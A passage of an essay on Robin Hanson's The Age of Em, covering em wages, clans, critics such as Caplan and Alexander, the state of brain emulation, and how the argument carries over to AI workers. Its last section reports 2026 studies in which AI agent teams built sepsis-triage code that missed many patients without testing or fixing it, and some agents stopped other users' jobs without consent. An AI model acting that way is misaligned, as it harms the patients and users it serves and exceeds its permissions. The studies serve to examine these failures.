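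Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear too. Good lawyers are expensive today partly because they are scarce, but firms could make the best em lawyer as plentiful as any other worker. Hanson therefore expected the em economy to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours does. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted this passage on Econlib when the book came out. The argument rests on Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory that wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow output. Caplan wrote that the theory had been a "colossal failure" for centuries but would hold once people could copy minds like software.

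In the same passage Hanson stated two conditions: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they must not have organised to avoid competing. Governments could also set minimum wages. Hanson told io9 that employers would evade such laws with hidden copies, and that places with high minimum wages would be at a disadvantage against places without them. In his 2012 talk he said that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling. This may be right, but it is a judgement about politics that supply and demand alone cannot establish.

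A factor of four would also greatly change how ems live. An em who rents its computer around the clock and works 12 hours a day, as Hanson expected, needs an hourly wage of twice the hardware cost. At four times the cost it could work six hours a day, and at exactly the cost it could never rest. Competition pushes wages down towards the hardware cost. A copy who works for eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work as an em who works eight hours and rests for 16. Hanson calls these copies "spurs" and expected them to do most of the work. They fit his scenario only if ems come to think of ending as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying.

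### Clans and growth

If firms can copy the best worker for a job without limit, they have little reason to employ the hundredth best. Hanson concluded that most wages would go to the copies of about 1,000 people. He calls the copies of one person a clan. He expected clan members to trust each other more than family members or identical twins do now, so he thought clans would borrow money, take legal responsibility and bargain over pay as units.

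Economics supports the first half of this much better than the second. In 1994 Hanson had written that some families of copies might be very loyal "while others might fight constantly". Fitch raised the same doubt, suggesting that nearly identical people may quarrel most bitterly over their remaining differences. Loyal clans would also be a problem for the wage argument. If only a few clans supplied each kind of work, and each could bargain as one, they might fairly easily agree not to undercut each other. Hanson's best defense against this is competition from outsiders, since he had argued that an upload new to a trade would train for it whenever the wage was high enough to cover the cost.

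Hanson again used the historical growth modes to estimate how fast the economy would grow, but he added an estimate from engineering. A worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500, so adding machines alone does little to raise output. But if factories could make the workers too, the economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson estimated that machine shops and factories need one to three months to make machines equivalent to their own. Combining this with the historical trend, he arrived at a doubling time of a few weeks. The one-to-three-month estimate covers the machines inside a factory, but a growing economy also needs buildings, mines and power stations. Hanson did not think that ems' ability to run faster than humans would make much difference to growth, which separates his forecast from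 Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation.

### Which conclusions need human minds

In the 2012 talk, Hanson sorted his conclusions by the assumptions they required. Some required only a large, rich economy, others required any kind of robot that firms could copy, and the rest required emulations in particular. The book's main claims can be sorted the same way.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Larger organisations and more specialised work | A bigger, richer economy |
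| Wages close to the cost of running a worker | Workers that firms can copy, and competition |
| An economy that doubles in weeks or months | Workers that factories can make |
| A few originals supplying most of the labour | Cheap copying, and competition |
| Clans that act as units in law and finance | Trust between copies of one person |
| Spurs doing most of the work | Willingness to end after a few hours |
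| Hour-long tasks, swearing, romance and religion | Human brains and human habits |

Economists have reached the wage result without assuming anything about human-like minds. Hanson did so himself in an earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, in which wages can fall along with the price of computers once machines do most jobs. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to perform all economically valuable work. He found that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the work, meaning what that power could earn in its best other use.

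Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues, like Hanson, that a flood of new labour could lower wages, but it adds that enough new capital or better technology could offset the fall. Hanson told MIT IDE that when machines are very different from people, it is more plausible that people and machines will each keep many jobs they do better. Ems would compete with humans for nearly every job because they are so similar to them. The wage argument would apply fully to other machines only if they became good at nearly every job in some other way.

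The conclusions about culture are weaker even for ems. Hanson expected them to value honour, hierarchy, religion and hard work more than people in rich countries do now. He reasoned that farming societies had imposed such values on former foragers, that wealth has since let people drift back towards a forager's outlook, and that poverty would reverse the drift. He told Fitch that the assumption behind this was "certainly questionable (but plausible-enough)", which makes it hard to count as consensus social science.

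### The record of past forecasts

Hanson knew that many readers would think the exercise hopeless, and he defended it with examples of forecasts that had worked. The cost of batteries and solar cells falls predictably as manufacturers make more of them. Researchers scored about a thousand published forecasts of technical milestones and found that they did significantly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* was right about 80% of the time on computing and communications and about half the time on other technology. The engineer John Watkins foresaw many basic features of modern life in 1900. Hanson himself had worked from 1984 to 1993 on Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents, and he wrote that its members correctly anticipated many key aspects of the Web.

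Alexander admired the book but thought that Hanson was overstating his case. Apart from Watkins, these forecasters had looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and most of them had predicted simple quantities rather than whole societies. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions to be even somewhat correct. Watkins was right that people would telephone anywhere in the world and send pictures over long distances, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples, the extermination of all animals and insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. Watkins had assumed that unnecessary letters would disappear from English, and Alexander thought Hanson risked a similar mistake by often assuming that a more competitive world will adopt more efficient institutions.

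Eight out of 28 is close to the 30% Hanson hoped for, but the two figures measure different things. The larger problem is that most of his examples concern which technologies will arrive, when, and at what cost, whereas he assumes a technology and tries to work out its social effects. Xanadu is the closest parallel, since its members had to think about how people would use linked documents before many people had any. But it is a single case, Hanson chose it afterwards, and he was part of it. A proper test would collect many old predictions about the social effects of inventions, including forgotten ones, and count how often they were right.

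### Creatures smarter than us

In *Finale*, the book's closing chapter, Hanson answers a new form of Vinge's objection. Some readers of his drafts accepted that social scientists can foresee a good deal about worlds like ours, but held that nobody can foresee the behaviour of creatures much smarter than us. Ems would be smarter than us in several ways, so these readers thought the book could not succeed. Hanson replied that, by this reasoning, social scientists should be worse at predicting clever people, or at least people cleverer than the typical social scientist, which he said "seems incorrect to me."

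This defends the book quite well. Economists have no special trouble analysing the labour market for physicists, and anyone can predict that a larger prize will attract more chess champions without following a champion's thoughts. Ems would mostly be very able people running on fast computers. Vinge would have called them "weakly" superhuman, and his case for an opaque future relied much more on minds of a different kind.

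The reply is much weaker for those minds. Social scientists can predict clever people because they have observed many of them, and because clever people want much the same things as everybody else and live under the same laws. The difference in intelligence is also small. None of this would be true of a mind designed from scratch or one that had redesigned itself. Hanson's 1998 answer to the goldfish comparison addressed such minds, but it was about understanding them rather than predicting them.

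Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a more useful way to think about the problem. He calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't sharply predict what it can and can't do there. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice still knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

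Hanson's wage argument assumes only that workers can multiply and that they compete for jobs under rules they can't easily change. It doesn't depend on how workers think. People usually work within such rules, so it is reasonable to expect the same of ems. A different kind of mind might get what it wants outside the market, or might cooperate so closely with others like it that they stopped competing, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2008.

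## Reviewers' objections and the arrival of a different kind of AI, 2016 to 2026

Many reviewers of *The Age of Em* were willing to imagine a world of brain emulations but doubted that social science could describe it. Hanson replied to many of them on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

### Is social science good enough?

In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson collected complaints that he thought were really about social science in general. Jonathan Cowie, a reviewer with a background in biology, said that applying findings about living people to what would in effect be machine code was "an apples and oranges thing". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought Hanson's ems were more rational than people usually are. Hanson replied that most social theory is not so fragile, since economists apply it reasonably well to very different countries and to people who lived thousands of years ago. He expected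 it to still apply if brains were made of something else.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias expected economics to describe even extraterrestrials, but did not expect them to form couples or enjoy leisure as humans do. Others pointed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings, especially in psychology, failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. They also noted that psychologists mostly study people from rich Western societies. Hanson answered that sloppy research on a topic is little evidence of how far good research on it would generalise. He said he had tried to use the less sloppy work and flag his weaker guesses. Hanson had also forecast what male and female ems would find attractive, and the Financial Times called these forecasts old-fashioned. In *FT Reviews Age of Em*, he responded by citing studies that had found the same preferences across many cultures.

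Hanson's defence works better for economics than for the other fields he uses. A model of supply and demand doesn't depend on any one experiment, but his forecast of hour-long tasks is based on a few papers on fatigue and would have little support if they were wrong.

Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Hanson about a draft of the book, objected to passages about private law enforcement, extra votes for faster ems, and deleting ems who could not pay for their storage. He saw these as libertarian politics "masquerading as (impartial) social science". In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson took him to be denying that anyone can predict choices that involve ethics, and suspected that he would have objected much less to a forecast of more equality. Hanson may have been right, but Danaylov had written that social science could never justify such arrangements, which is a separate question from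 whether it can predict them. Hanson had also assumed light regulation from the start, so some of the book's politics came from his assumptions and not from social science.

### Caplan's docile ems

Bryan Caplan, a fellow libertarian and Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, admired the project. On Econlib, he called it "hard social science fiction", meaning that it tries to obey the known laws of social science as hard science fiction obeys those of physics. But he thought that everything in it depended on which people get copied, and that no standard academic theory settles this. Caplan expected firms to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, and to treat the copies as slaves. If so, he wrote in another Econlib post (2016), "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong".

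Caplan's argument that ems would be enslaved is economic. Morality and law aside, he wrote on Econlib, employers refrain from enslaving workers only because they don't know what each worker is capable of. With ems, they could find out by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives, and seeing what they achieved. They could then demand as much from every other copy under threat of pain. Caplan saw little danger of a revolt, since employers would have chosen docile people to copy.

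Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was fierce, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. He thought that the few hundred most productive people alive were the best guide to ems, and that nobody gets more work out of them by torture. In *Caplan Debate Status* he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will.

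Hanson had many studies of what makes employees productive, and Caplan cited none showing that robot-like workers do better. But no employer in those studies could copy a worker and try out a threat on the copy first. The studies make Caplan's scheme look unlikely for creative work but don't rule it out, and they don't show whether governments would forbid it.

Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of the book, so he challenged Caplan to check five pages at random. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and in *Hanson's Predictions* he lowered his estimate to 80% wrong. Hanson counted the verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Of the 23 passages Caplan had commented on, he set aside four where he thought Caplan had misread him, quarrelled over a word or given no verdict. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those disagreements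 came from the idea that ems would be robot-like, and Hanson said that without it he would be only 31% wrong. This assumes that Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six. If those six are left out instead, Caplan disagreed with six of 13, or 46%.

Some other disagreements were about ordinary economics. Caplan asked why ems would crowd into huge cities if they could meet in virtual reality. Hanson answered that a very fast em would notice the delay in signals from across a city, so it would want to be near its colleagues. Caplan also argued that the world economy could never double in a year, let alone a month, because something as simple as zoning could prevent it. Hanson replied that people could have said much the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed such obstacles might quickly dominate the others.

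### Edited minds

Hanson's book allows for small changes to em minds, such as one that suppresses sexual desire. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, saw no reason why employers would stop there. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies and restore any damaged mind from a backup. Firms could give every worker the equivalent of a stimulant that acts only on the useful parts of the brain. They might even control the switch to a worker's reward centre, so that the worker only wanted to think about the task. Alexander expected such ems to be hardly different from machines. Another reader, Rafal Smigrodzki, pointed out that if ems were no longer like us, much of the detailed research on humans that Hanson's method relies on would not apply to them.

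Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design". He argued that breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, and that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. He also argued that workers who attend only to their task often lose out to those who build relationships and play office politics, and that love and sex help maintain relationships. Since these habits helped our ancestors compete, Hanson expected firms to repair and reuse them instead of starting from scratch.

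Breaks and mind-wandering are good examples, but office politics is a poor one, because a worker who is good at it gains at the expense of colleagues, and a firm that could edit it out might want to. Most of Hanson's workers also wouldn't need lasting relationships, since he expected short-lived copies to do most of the work.

He also argued that the brain is a large, messy system that nobody designed to be easy to modify. A commenter granted this for subtle changes but noted that people have long made crude ones, such as by chewing coca leaves. One reply was that much of economics would still describe people who were "taking amphetamines, or castrated". This is probably true, but it defends only the economic part of the forecast. Hanson defended the assumption that ems would have human traits only for the early em era. That era would last a year or two by the calendar but thousands of years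 for fast ems, which would give them a long time to experiment with changes to their minds.

### Other authors, other futures

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute reviewed the book in the journal Futures, under the title *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017). He called it by far the most detailed description of an em world and welcomed its use of social science, but wrote that "different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic". His example was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events so that the prices can guide decisions. Hanson had promoted them for years, and his ems adopt them.

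Hanson replied in *Baum on Age of Em* that futurists often imagine better machines but assume that institutions will not improve, though a more competitive world should adopt better institutions too. An essay in Washington Monthly doubted that competition works this way. It argued that organisations in real markets converge only to a limited extent, and at least as much because of politics and the tendency of like to associate with like as because they have found what is efficient. On this view, social science can identify the forces that limit the range of futures but shouldn't aim at specific predictions.

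The dispute with Caplan supports Baum, because two economists from the same university, with similar politics, started from the same technology and disagreed about most of the passages they checked. The political scientist Paul Musgrave also used standard social science, but from another part of it, and came to a different conclusion again. In *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, Musgrave (2016) thought the book too optimistic because it has only two and a half pages on war. Ems would care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which are hard to divide, and he thought this would make war more likely. War could in turn produce strong central governments, which have no place in Hanson's lightly regulated world.

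He was still grateful for the book. He called it "exotic social science", by analogy with exotic physics, and thought it raised a question social scientists ought to ask: which features of human society would appear among any large group of agents, and which come from our biology.

Anders Sandberg, whose roadmap with Nick Bostrom was long the standard reference on brain emulation, valued the scenario as a starting point. In *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, he suggested looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically change the outcome. He called workers that firms can copy "economic plutonium", and thought the economic argument was fairly robust whatever the sociological details and seemed to hold for AI as well as for ems.

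### Which came first

Hanson had assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. According to Alexander, Hanson had asked AI experts he met how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human level, so he concluded that human-level AI was at least 400 years off. He thought emulation might take about a century. Alexander objected that hundreds of AI researchers had given estimates of less than 50 years in surveys, and that Hanson did not seem to have asked a single neuroscientist about emulation. He added that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology, citing the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did not flap its wings.

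Brain emulation is still far away. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that nobody had recorded the activity of any animal's full brain neuron by neuron. *Notable Progress Has Been Made in Whole Brain Emulation* describes how researchers mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and simulated it, but with simplified neurons and no body. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to the 2025 report. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote that report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that checking the computer's tracing of the wiring by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons writes that fewer than 500 people in the world work on emulation. The Allen Institute says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

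Machine learning has advanced much faster. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that a large number of OpenAI's agents worked together to produce the company's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It also cites a projection that Claude Code, a programming agent, would write more than 20% of the public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. There is no agreed measure of "halfway to human ability", but AI now does research mathematics and nobody can yet emulate a mouse, so Hanson's assumption is very unlikely to come true.

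Hanson's fallback, from an older post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, was that if no single team invents an AI that can do everything, there should still be plenty of work for ems whenever they arrive. He thought his scenario would remain "pretty relevant" even if working ems collected only 10% of world income. The wage argument might still hold in that case, but the culture of such a world would depend much more on whoever or whatever earned the other 90%.

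By 2023 he no longer tied his forecast to ems. In the post with his latest growth forecast, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes at length, he expected AI to cause the next jump in growth, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". He expected AIs other than ems to be stranger and more culturally distant from us. He still reasoned as an economist, comparing AI ventures to today's large organisations, which competition keeps tolerable. He thought some ventures might suffer the equivalent of a coup, but that humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the world.

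He was much less confident about the details. He wrote that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control 20th-century organisations, and that "we now know very little about the details of future AI-based ventures". He therefore advised leaving most of the work of controlling AI until later. His doubt about the details is quite close to the milder claim Vinge had settled on in 1998, that the world after superhuman AI would be less knowable than earlier futures. The critic who quoted him objected that he was describing a world in which superhuman AI already exists and has not killed everyone, which was the point in dispute.

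### What carries over to AI workers

Hanson's conclusions that depend on copying apply best to trained AI models. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has computers for, so a few models could supply most of the labour, much as Hanson expected a few clans of ems to do. His idea of short-lived workers fits AI better than ems, because a firm can stop an agent after one task without first finding a person willing to end. The wage result also applies, but only to jobs in which AI can fully replace people.

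Hanson's forecasts about daily life and culture don't apply to today's AI models, because they depend on minds being copied from human brains. AI models learn from human writing, so they may talk as if they get tired or fall in love, but this is no reason to think they need rest or company.

Today's agents resemble Caplan's ems more than Hanson's in their motivation. Caplan had written on Econlib that ems and other AIs would differ only modestly, because we would choose robot-like people to copy. AI developers can train a model to follow instructions closely, so they don't have to search for such people.

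It is harder to say whether findings about human groups and organisations apply to AI. Three studies from late 2026 are relevant, though none was designed to test Hanson's argument.

### AI agents in groups

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) why a team of AI agents may behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

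With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s psychology experiments in which people were slower to help in an emergency when they thought others were present. They had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the original difference.

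The remedy was also one a manager might try with people. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, helped on most models, and adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

This is encouraging for Hanson, because an idea from human psychology helped identify both the problem and a fix. But the cause may differ from the one in humans. Bystanders may assume that somebody else will act, whereas these agents mostly kept to their assigned tasks, as they had been trained to. Nothing known about human groups would predict a gap of 59 points for one model and 1 point for another. On a second task, recommending news articles, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

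Paliskara and colleagues studied AI agents that work for different people and share something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per person. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12% and the single agent 32%.

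An economist would expect separate parties to have trouble sharing a common budget, and some agents did spend it on jobs that never finished. But many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An agent that was self-interested or loyal to one user would at least have submitted its user's jobs. The models also differed in how they treated other users' jobs. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents stopped or shrank them without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

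Instructions could change the results greatly. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time and the single agent 84.3%. After the researchers told the team's agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call, the teams succeeded 95.3% of the time. A forecaster who wants to know how AI agents will share resources therefore has to know what their makers and users will tell them, and those instructions are much less stable than human nature.

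Copies of a model that read the same prompt also tend to make the same choice, a problem that groups of people seldom face. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Giving each agent a different number, and so a reason to choose differently, raised the average for one model from 6.0 jobs to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, the average fell to 5.12.

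Hanson expected copies of one person to trust each other and act as a unit. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all ran on one model and shared a goal, yet a single agent usually did better than a team. Ems from one clan would remember the same childhood and could learn over time how their copies behave, while these agents began each run with no shared history beyond their training. Even so, the results suggest that being alike is not enough to make copies work well together.
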